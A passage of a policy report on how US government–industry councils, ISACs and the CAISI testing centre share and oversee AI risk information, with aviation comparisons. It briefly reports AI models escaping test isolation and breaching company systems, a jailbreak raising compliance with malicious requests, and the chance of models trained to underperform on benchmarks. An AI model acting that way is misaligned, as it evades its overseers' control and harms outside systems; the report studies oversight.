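| Distributing | The member, through the colour marking, and the analysts | Anything the member wants to keep from outsiders |

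Members want analysts to be selective, since nobody can act on every warning. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by the ISAC for information technology companies (IT-ISAC), describes "actionable, prioritized reporting" as one of an ISAC's key roles. But an outsider who sees only the alerts marked "clear" can't tell whether the analysts ranked a threat low or never heard of it.

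ISACs also deal mainly with threats to their members. A bank that reports an attack is warning others about a criminal, but it has much less reason to report that its own product is harming customers. Even a well-run ISAC is therefore a poor place to learn about the risks its members create for everyone else.

### The 2015 act and its lapses

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies most of their legal protection when they share threat information. It shields them from antitrust claims and from liability for sharing in authorised ways, and exempts what they share from federal and state disclosure laws. Companies must remove personal information before sharing. Regulators cannot use the information in proceedings against the companies, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, and the act protects companies more strongly against lawsuits if they share through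 channels run by the Department of Homeland Security.

The act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it. Congress let it lapse from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long extension. He wants the bill to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

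The lapses offer a rough test of whether companies share less without legal protection. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat reports, had expected serious harm if the law was not renewed. The line above his article, *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015* (2025), predicted "a considerable blow". In October 2026 he said that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

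This is only weak evidence that companies would share without the act. The longer lapse lasted six weeks, and companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the protections. Daniel's members were also already used to sharing. The bank in the example might behave differently if it had never filed a report and its lawyers thought the law was gone permanently.

The act also affects which risks companies feel safe discussing, because it protects only certain kinds of information. Congress wrote it before today's AI models existed, and the Congressional Research Service says it does not specifically address AI. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would still add some terms, such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. According to Bureaucracy Times,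 GAO told Congress in November 2026 that experts considered uncertainty about liability a main reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools.

A legal duty to report would make officials less dependent on companies' goodwill. In 2022 Congress ordered companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule that would put this into effect, and the White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026.

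### Councils that industry ran

Companies that run essential services also advise the government in private. From 2006 they did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework covering 16 sectors such as energy, water and finance. Each sector had a council of companies and trade associations, paired with a council of officials.

Under DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022), the industry councils were "self-organized, self-run, and self-governed". The lead agency for each sector had to confirm every year that its council was balanced, but only among owners, operators and trade associations. A hospital chain could join the health council, but a patients' group had no obvious way to do so. Outside experts who worked in the field could attend by invitation but could not help form the recommendations.

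Because CIPAC was exempt from FACA, it normally met in private. Participants needed written permission from the federal officer in charge to tell the public or the press what they had learned there. They had to declare conflicts of interest and withdraw where someone might reasonably question their impartiality. In practice, member organisations resolved many conflicts themselves. In a guide for participants, CISA (2024) said it would assume they had done so unless told otherwise.

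The government still had some control over the agenda. The federal officer had to check that each proposed agenda fitted CIPAC's purpose, and another federal employee attended every meeting. An agency could also set up a group on an urgent threat and chair it alone. But the companies could meet without officials whenever they liked, and those meetings generally did not count as CIPAC's unless the government had asked for the companies' joint advice.

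Freedom-of-information law still applied to CIPAC's records. CISA posted short agendas online and had to record who attended each meeting, what they discussed and what they concluded. Anyone could request these records, although officials could withhold trade secrets, classified material and some internal deliberations. The law covers documents the government holds, so if the companies agreed among themselves before meeting officials to leave out a risk, there might be no federal record to request. EPIC ran into a similar problem with the drone committee, which did not have to release task-group papers it had never received.

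An exemption from FACA allows secrecy but does not require it. The Cyber Safety Review Board was also exempt, but the Department of Homeland Security promised at the start to publish the board's recommendations, with redactions where necessary. Outsiders could therefore read the board's conclusions about Microsoft even though they had not heard the discussion.

### What changed with the new councils

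DHS renewed CIPAC for two years in September 2024. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, ended it in March 2025 along with seven other bodies. One of these was the AI Safety and Security Board, whose members the department had already dismissed. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cited President Trump's order to shrink the federal bureaucracy and gave no reason specific to CIPAC. The companies could still talk to each other and to individual officials, but they lost their legal route for giving the government joint advice in private.

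The replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), came on 1 July 2026, almost sixteen months later. Like CIPAC, it is exempt from open-meetings law, although CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* described the exemption as a key difference between the two. Meetings are again closed, and CISA must post an agenda for each one, according to AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure*.

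The bigger change is in who controls membership. The CISA director can now approve or remove any member of a sector council, according to CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a commentary by a former CISA official. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* reports that CISA must also approve the councils, their leaders and their outside experts, and that the director can appoint extra participants.

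| | CIPAC, 2006–2025 | ANCHOR-CI, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Mainly 16 sectors, with some cross-sector groups | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional councils |
| Who chooses industry's members | The industry councils, with yearly recognition from an agency | CISA, which can also remove them |
| FACA | Exempt | Exempt |
| Meetings | Normally closed, with short public agendas | Closed, with public agendas |
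| Freedom-of-information law | Applies | Applies |

The CISA director's power to appoint council members could widen the agenda. The former official recalled that the old councils' membership could be stagnant and that some sectors put up barriers to newcomers. If the companies already on a council would rather not discuss their dependence on one cloud provider, the director can now appoint someone who will raise it. The new cross-sector councils are also suited to discussing a weakness that affects hospitals, pipelines and banks at once.

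But the director can use the same power to narrow the agenda. A company that wants to discuss how cuts at CISA have weakened the country's defences now has to consider whether it might lose its seat, even if no one threatens it. FACA's balance rule does not apply. Because the meetings are closed, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the director removed a member for poor attendance or for raising an unwelcome subject.

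Much depends on the bylaws, which CISA had not yet written when it announced the councils. According to an article in HSToday, CISA's notice left out many of the rules in CIPAC's charter, such as those on ethics, membership lists and record-keeping. The article's writer, Kelly Rae Murray, runs a group that favours self-governing councils, but readers can check her point against the old charter. Record-keeping matters most for freedom-of-information requests, because people can obtain minutes only if someone took them.

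WaterISAC, which serves water companies, warned in *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) that the new councils lack the liability protections that had given CIPAC's members the confidence to share information. But CIPAC's 2022 charter contained no such protections. It instructed participants to mark information that other laws protected. The 2015 act is one of those laws, so its expiry might worry council members more than the change of framework.

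### What the AI arrangements cover

AI is not among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, although an August 2026 report urged the government to add it (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). AI developers therefore had no sector council of their own under CIPAC. ANCHOR-CI's industry councils could include one for them, but governments and companies have also been designing separate channels for AI.

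The Trump administration's July 2025 plan included an AI-ISAC that would share intelligence about threats to AI security. In February 2026 CISA's Nick Andersen described it as a "pre-decisional memo" moving through government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. IT-ISAC argued that a new centre was unnecessary because AI is one of many tools attackers use and existing ISACs already share warnings about it. A new centre would compete with IT-ISAC, but IT-ISAC's concern that a separate centre could split up reports of the same attack is reasonable.

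In June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It must coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the flaws and decide which to fix first, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The White House announced the group in July. Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that it included developers of open-source models but did not name them, Claims Journal reported. Outsiders therefore do not know exactly who helps decide which flaws to fix first.

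In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' trade group, announced that its members had agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. No government is a party to the agreement, so this is self-regulation, not a joint body, though officials could learn from what members choose to pass on.

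| Arrangement | Main risks covered | Main risks left out |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Attacks on AI systems or with their help | Harm without an attacker, such as a chatbot's effect on a lonely user |
| AI coordination group, July 2026 | Software flaws, particularly those that AI systems find | Misuse other than hacking; most misbehaviour by the models themselves |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities in advanced models | Lost jobs, discrimination and other everyday harms |

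OpenAI said that during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The coordination group could help fix any software flaws the models had used, but why the models behaved that way and whether OpenAI had taken enough care are not questions about software flaws. Members of the Frontier Model Forum might discuss those questions under their agreement, but they would not have to tell the public.

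All three arrangements put security first, with good reason. A warning about a software flaw is useful within hours and dangerous in the wrong hands, so it needs a fast, private channel. Researchers can study job losses more slowly and in public. But nobody has built a comparable channel for other risks, so officials may hear about hackers every week and come to think of AI risk mainly as hacking.

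### The test from aviation

American aviation is the best-known case of confidential sharing. Under one programme, a pilot who makes a mistake can report it to a committee with one member each from the airline, the pilots' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The three try to agree on a response, usually retraining instead of punishment. The programme excludes crimes, drug or alcohol use and deliberate falsification. Airlines also collect data from their aircraft's recorders. Since 2007 they have pooled the reports and recorder data, without names, in a system run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

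The Commercial Aviation Safety Team decides what to do about the most serious hazards. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed it in the late 1990s and set out to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 per cent in ten years. The FAA says the risk fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The team then aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025.

Confidential sharing can explain only part of the impressive first figure. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other work. The pooled system began only near the end of the ten years, though some airlines had been collecting reports and flight data since the 1990s. In its early years the team relied heavily on published investigations of past crashes. These drew attention to problems such as pilots flying sound aircraft into the ground, and the FAA made equipment that warns of this danger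 compulsory. The results are therefore better evidence for cooperation backed by public investigations and a strong regulator than for secrecy.

In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board and exposing a weakness in the system. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of the FAA, then examined FAA data and reports from voluntary programmes. It found 15,214 occasions near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter were less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, about two a month, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

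The FAA had much of this information before the crash, so a lack of data does not explain why it failed to act. Secrecy was only part of the problem, because NASA publishes some pilots' reports without names, and a few of those described close calls with helicopters at the airport. But outsiders did not have the total, 85, until investigators published it after the crash. With that figure earlier, a local official or a pilots' union could have asked the FAA every month why it had not moved the helicopter route.

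AI has no federal counterpart to that investigator. Sharing in aviation also works because people know when a plane has crashed, whether or not the airline reports it, and because researchers can calculate crashes per flight. An AI model can give someone dangerous help without anyone finding out except the user and perhaps the developer. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but officials still depend on the developers to notice them.

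Airlines have a regulator that can ground their aircraft, which makes a confidential programme attractive by comparison. CAISSI has no such power over AI developers. Airlines also seldom gain by hiding a hazard from each other, whereas an AI developer that describes a dangerous capability may reveal to its rivals how far ahead it is.

Unions take part in aviation's programmes, so the people who see mistakes first have a say in what happens to their reports. None of the AI arrangements is known to give developers' staff a similar role. Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI. An incident at one of dozens of airlines can stay anonymous once analysts remove the name and date. Only five developers have testing agreements with CAISSI, and if one of them reported that its most advanced model had escaped from a test, the other four could probably guess which it was.

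## When government directs the assessors

Although developers decide which models CAISSI can test, the Commerce Department and the White House decide who runs the centre, which risks it tests for and what it may publish. Officials can use those powers to narrow an agenda without changing any findings. The EPA did so in 2017 when it barred its own grant holders from its committees, and the Department of Homeland Security did so in 2025 when it dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board during an inquiry. CAISSI still tests models, but since 2023 officials have renamed it twice, rewritten its mission and restricted its reports, and three directors have left or been removed.

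### The safety institute and its consortium

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions. Its mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In February 2024 the department added a consortium of more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as well as universities and civil society groups. Members would contribute expertise to help NIST write guidelines on subjects listed in its agreement with them, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and labelling AI-generated images.

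NIST revised its agreement with members after President Trump took office. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it asked of members. The old agreement had encouraged work to address models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth, and to trace where digital content came from. In the new one, NIST asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", and asked one working group for testing tools that would strengthen America's position in AI.

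A government agency made the change, and nothing in Wired's account suggests that companies asked for it. But the agreement only set out what NIST wanted help with, so a university in the consortium could go on studying discrimination with other funding. NIST has since described a consortium that will focus on AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

### "Safety" leaves the title

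The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported fears of large layoffs. The administration left the institute out of that month's AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. But in late May, officials still planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name, according to two unnamed sources in Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). An early draft of the press release listed largely the same responsibilities as before.

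A few days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre's new mission, set out in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and no longer included individual rights.

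The word "demonstrable" could exclude more than it seems to, because a risk that nobody has measured is hard to demonstrate. A centre that works only on demonstrable risks may never make the first measurement. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that in August 2026 Meta became the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A year earlier, a manager at the centre might have struggled to justify much work on the risk of such a breach.

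Lutnick also told the centre to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This duty can conflict with the centre's testing. If the centre found a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to support the rules the centre has to oppose.

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group that favours AI oversight, described the announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That is a fair description of the work on hacking and biological weapons, because the centre kept both subjects, but it is much less true for concerns such as models that discriminate against job applicants.

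### Testing Chinese models in public

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told the centre to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". In September the centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

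In November 2025 CAISI rated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. It later rated DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, an OpenAI model eight months older, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In its own report, DeepSeek had rated the model roughly level with much newer American systems.

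These results suited an administration that wanted customers to buy American. The results may still be correct, and DeepSeek had its own reasons to rate its model highly. Outsiders can download the models and repeat the tests, which gives the centre a reason to be careful.

The centre's choice of what to publish is more open to question than its figures. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published reports on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre's best-known reports under its new name rate Chinese models and use American ones for comparison. Someone who read only those reports would learn much more about DeepSeek's weaknesses than about those of the models most Americans use. The imbalance probably exists partly because the centre can get access to Chinese models more easily.

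### Directors and reports in 2026

Much of what the public knows about the centre's troubles in 2026 comes from anonymous sources. The table separates their accounts from what officials have confirmed or published.

| Month | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Commerce chose Chris Fall as director instead of Collin Burns | The White House pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic |
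| June | Trump's order gave a classified test of hacking ability to other agencies | Officials told the centre to pause its public reports |
| July | Fall resigned, and the head of NIST became acting director | Commerce had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary |
| October | Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force | Three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House |
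| November | The centre still had no permanent director | Officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office |

Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lasted four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department thanked him and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to Washington Post sources cited in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared it a "supply chain risk".

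Burns's position raised a reasonable concern about conflict of interest, because he would have overseen tests of both his former employer's models and its rivals'. But officials knew where he had worked when they hired him, and recusal is the usual remedy for such a conflict. If the Post's sources are right, the objection was to Anthropic's quarrel with the government, which recusal would not have solved.

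Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, stayed for three months. After he resigned, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). When the Commerce Department announced him in April as "the next Director", the statement Mitchell quotes did not mention a short term. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still doing Fall's job as well as his own.

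Control over publication is a more direct test of the centre's independence. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account, including that the centre was expected to continue its internal testing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

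The Journal's sources described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a contest inside the government. Some officials thought it gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Companies do not seem to have been behind the order. OpenAI had called for a stronger centre only the week before.

The halt was also less complete than some accounts imply. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the Journal's story. In July the centre and the British institute published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. Officials therefore either made exceptions for Chinese models or paused only some kinds of report.

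Members of both parties objected. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that its reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

In August Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the halt in reports and the removal of web pages about the centre's agreements with companies. Khanna (2026) also complained, citing press reports, that the latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The Action Plan had called for that work, so the omission is hard to explain as an announced change of priorities. His letter adds little new evidence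 because it relies on the same press coverage. It also describes Fall as "ousted", while the department says he resigned.

### The framework nobody published

The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for testing advanced models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and officials decide whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order made the Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA responsible for a classified benchmark of hacking ability. It let the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

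The White House finished the framework in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. This was a reasonable place to start, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. But hacking ability could now determine which models officials examine early. A model that was very good at designing a pathogen but poor at breaking into networks might fall below the threshold. CAISI's mission still includes biological and chemical risks, so its staff could test such a model if the developer had signed one of CAISI's own agreements.

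Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said the White House would give details only to companies taking part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the final text as of 10 September.

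It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn what American officials fear most. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and which "trusted partners" get early access. A White House official told Axios that leaving the framework's details unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

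A small developer that was not invited may not know whether its next model will be covered, while the three companies that commented on the draft have had months to prepare. Nolan reported that critics worried the government was quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the partners or even which companies were involved. Political direction and industry influence are hard to separate in this case because the government chose the secrecy and some companies may benefit from it.

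The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Closer to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced the White House task force that Jay Clayton chairs. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for artificial intelligence. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is not part of it.

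CISA's absence is odd because the June order gave its director a role in the hacking benchmark, and the agency runs the councils where power companies, hospitals and banks meet with the government. These organizations would suffer from many AI-enabled attacks but do not build the models. The task force can still consult them, but its members do not include the agency that already works with them. The task force also chose the three areas on which the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology must report, so its membership affects the council's work too.

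By October the testing centre's name also included "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists almost the same duties as Lutnick's 2025 statement, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the second renaming seems to have changed very little by itself.

Changing whom the staff answer to could matter far more. On 12 October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Reuters repeated the story in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach either side for comment. It also relayed a senior Commerce official's claim that Lutnick had invited Kratsios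 and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House was already helping to run the centre when the June halt began.

In November two former officials gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials withheld their names to protect current staff. The two stories support each other, but neither includes a document, and the same few people may have spoken to both outlets.

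CAISI was never legally independent of the president. It belongs to NIST, which is part of a department whose secretary the president can dismiss. Informal direction is a separate concern because it may leave no record. Congress can request a secretary's written order, but there may be nothing to request if a White House aide phones a tester to say that a report should wait.

### What Britain dropped

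Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name four months before the United States first renamed its own. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government's original plans for the institute had included tests for biased outputs, along with manipulation, privacy and effects on democratic institutions.

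Kyle said the change would protect citizens from people who used AI against Britain's institutions and way of life, and would help the economy grow. He also insisted that the institute's work would not change, which was true for most of its staff, who already worked on serious misuse and on whether people could keep control of AI systems. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, criticised the explicit exclusion of bias. Britain and the United States had just declined to sign the declaration at the Paris summit, and some observers suspected that ministers wanted to please Washington, though nobody has documented an American request.

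The UK AI Security Institute has since worked heavily on hacking. In 2026 it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on individual cyber skills at four levels of difficulty, and it uses simulated networks to see whether a model can sustain a long attack by itself. But it has also studied some of AI's effects on society. Its researchers helped run a study, published in Science in December 2025, of how far chatbots could shift the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people. Kyle's specific exclusion of bias is therefore a better guide to the institute's agenda than its new name. British equality and data protection regulators can still investigate biased AI, though they lack the institute's access to unreleased models.

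### Priorities and suppression

Kyle and Lutnick were entitled to choose, because voters can remove a government that neglects a risk they care about, but not a panel of toxicologists or computer scientists. An institute with a limited budget also has to leave something out, and technical staff choosing alone might prefer the problems they found most interesting.

Keeping assessors at a distance from the White House has disadvantages too. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The American centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model, but its results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article describes a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Assessors who reported to the White House might at least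 have been present for those discussions. They might also get more money, since Kratsios has already told Congress that the centre needs it. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported his remarks.

Britain's experience gives this argument some support. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer reports that the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. The British institute has continued to publish unwelcome findings about developers. But that record offers little evidence of what would happen if a finding embarrassed the prime minister.

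Critics of the American arrangement worry that officials could soften or withhold results to please the technology industry or avoid embarrassing the president. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. The same few White House officials now negotiate voluntary rules with companies and, if the October and November reports are right, supervise the people who test those companies' models, so an alarming result could upset a deal they had just made.

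The timing of a decision helps show whether it set a priority or suppressed a result. An official who blocks a finished report knows which company will benefit, while a minister who takes bias off the testing agenda before any tests have been run cannot. A decision is also easier to accept as priority-setting if a named person explains it publicly and another body takes over the dropped subject.

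The pattern of releases can give further evidence of why results are withheld. Suppose the centre has finished 20 evaluations, ten alarming and ten reassuring. A general pause would hold back all 20. If officials then released eight of the reassuring ones and one of the alarming ones, a security rule would be a poor explanation unless the nine withheld alarming ones contained dangerous details. Outsiders cannot run this check on CAISSI because no one has published a full list of its evaluations. Joint work with the British institute partly makes up for this, since British staff hold their own copy of the results and could notice a missing or altered finding.

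Altered findings sometimes come to light. In 2005 The New York Times published evidence that Philip Cooney, a White House official and former oil lobbyist, had edited federal climate reports to make the science look less certain. A former employee of the government's climate programme had supplied drafts with Cooney's handwritten changes. Cooney resigned within days, and ExxonMobil hired him.

By contrast, no news report or congressional letter about CAISSI documents a changed finding. The evidence of suppression is that reports were withheld and censorship results apparently disappeared, and the government has not explained either. In November, five months after the Journal's story, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. That is longer than the few weeks officials might ordinarily need to put a new order into effect. The White House did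 not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre.

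## Which safeguards keep a joint body independent

Six safeguards could protect a joint body's independence: a legal duty to publish, a right to choose topics, secure funding, a legal right to data, rules on conflicts of interest, and protection from dismissal. If CAISSI had a legal duty to publish, for example, the White House would have to release the centre's test reports or explain in writing why it was withholding them. The safeguards protect different parts of the agenda, and all of them have drawbacks.

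| Safeguard | Agenda decision it mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Right to choose topics | Which risks to include and how to word the question | Experts may neglect what worries voters |
| Secure funding | Which risks to include, when a study would annoy a funder | Legislators find it harder to stop paying for poor work |
| Legal right to data | What evidence to admit | Slower, more legalistic dealings with companies |
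| Conflict rules | How to score and rank the risks | Lost expertise |
| Duty to publish, with dissents | What to publish | Members compromise less, and companies may volunteer less |
| Protection from dismissal | All of them | Bad members keep their seats too |

One safeguard is rarely enough to keep a joint body independent. The Cyber Safety Review Board had good conflict-of-interest rules, but its Salt Typhoon inquiry still ended when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members. Subpoena power would not have prevented that either.

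Elected governments have a fair claim to choose what a joint body investigates. For the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Congress compromised by choosing a category of events before anyone knew which companies would fall into it. The law requires the board to investigate civil aircraft accidents, so nobody can quietly skip an embarrassing one, as officials did with the SolarWinds hack. The disadvantage is that investigators spend much of their time on small private planes.

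Secure funding usually means money committed several years ahead, like the EPA's five-year award to the Health Effects Institute. It lets a body finish a study that a funder has come to dislike, but it also ties up money that might be needed for a new risk. The NTSB has a weaker protection. It must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so legislators can see what the president's staff cut.

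A duty to publish is more useful if it covers dissents. When Thomas Metzinger lost the argument over red lines in the European expert group, he made his case in a newspaper. NTSB members who disagree with a report can attach their own statements to it. But members who can publish dissents have less reason to compromise, and a government that dislikes a report may use a dissent as an excuse to ignore it.

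Protection from dismissal supports the other five safeguards, because an official who can dismiss members can remove those who disagree instead of persuading them. But legal protection does not always prevent dismissal. The law allows the president to remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, who sued, arguing that the dismissal was unlawful.

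### Manufacturers in a crash investigation

The NTSB lets companies into only the part of an investigation where it needs their help. The maker of a new airliner knows more about its wiring than any government investigator does, so after a crash the board names "parties", typically the manufacturer, the airline and the unions, which send technical staff to work beside its own. The FAA is a party to every aviation investigation by law, and the board picks the others according to what it needs (NTSB, 2024).

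According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, party members report to the board, and nobody with a legal or litigation job may take part. The investigators work in groups, each covering a subject such as engines or maintenance records. The head of each group writes a factual report, the parties check it for errors, and the board puts it in a public file. After that, the board alone analyses the evidence and writes the report, though the parties may submit proposed findings, which also go into the public file. The board's five members vote on the probable cause.

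A manufacturer can therefore influence the evidence, but it cannot rank the causes or delay publication. Anyone can also compare the manufacturer's explanation of the crash with the board's.

Influence over the evidence can still matter a great deal. In the late 1990s the board's chairman, Jim Hall, asked RAND, an American research organisation, to examine how the board investigated major accidents. RAND's report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), criticised the board's reliance on the parties, because the companies best placed to help are often the ones that victims' families will sue. A manufacturer's engineer may be quicker to notice an airline's poor maintenance than a fault in the manufacturer's own part. The families have no representative in the investigation to object, because people with claims against the companies cannot be parties. RAND wanted the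 board to keep and strengthen the party system, and to use more outside experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories.

The system remained largely unchanged. The board opened a training academy in 2003, after RAND called for better training, and rewrote its investigation rules in 2017. But it still relies on parties for expertise that its own staff may lack.

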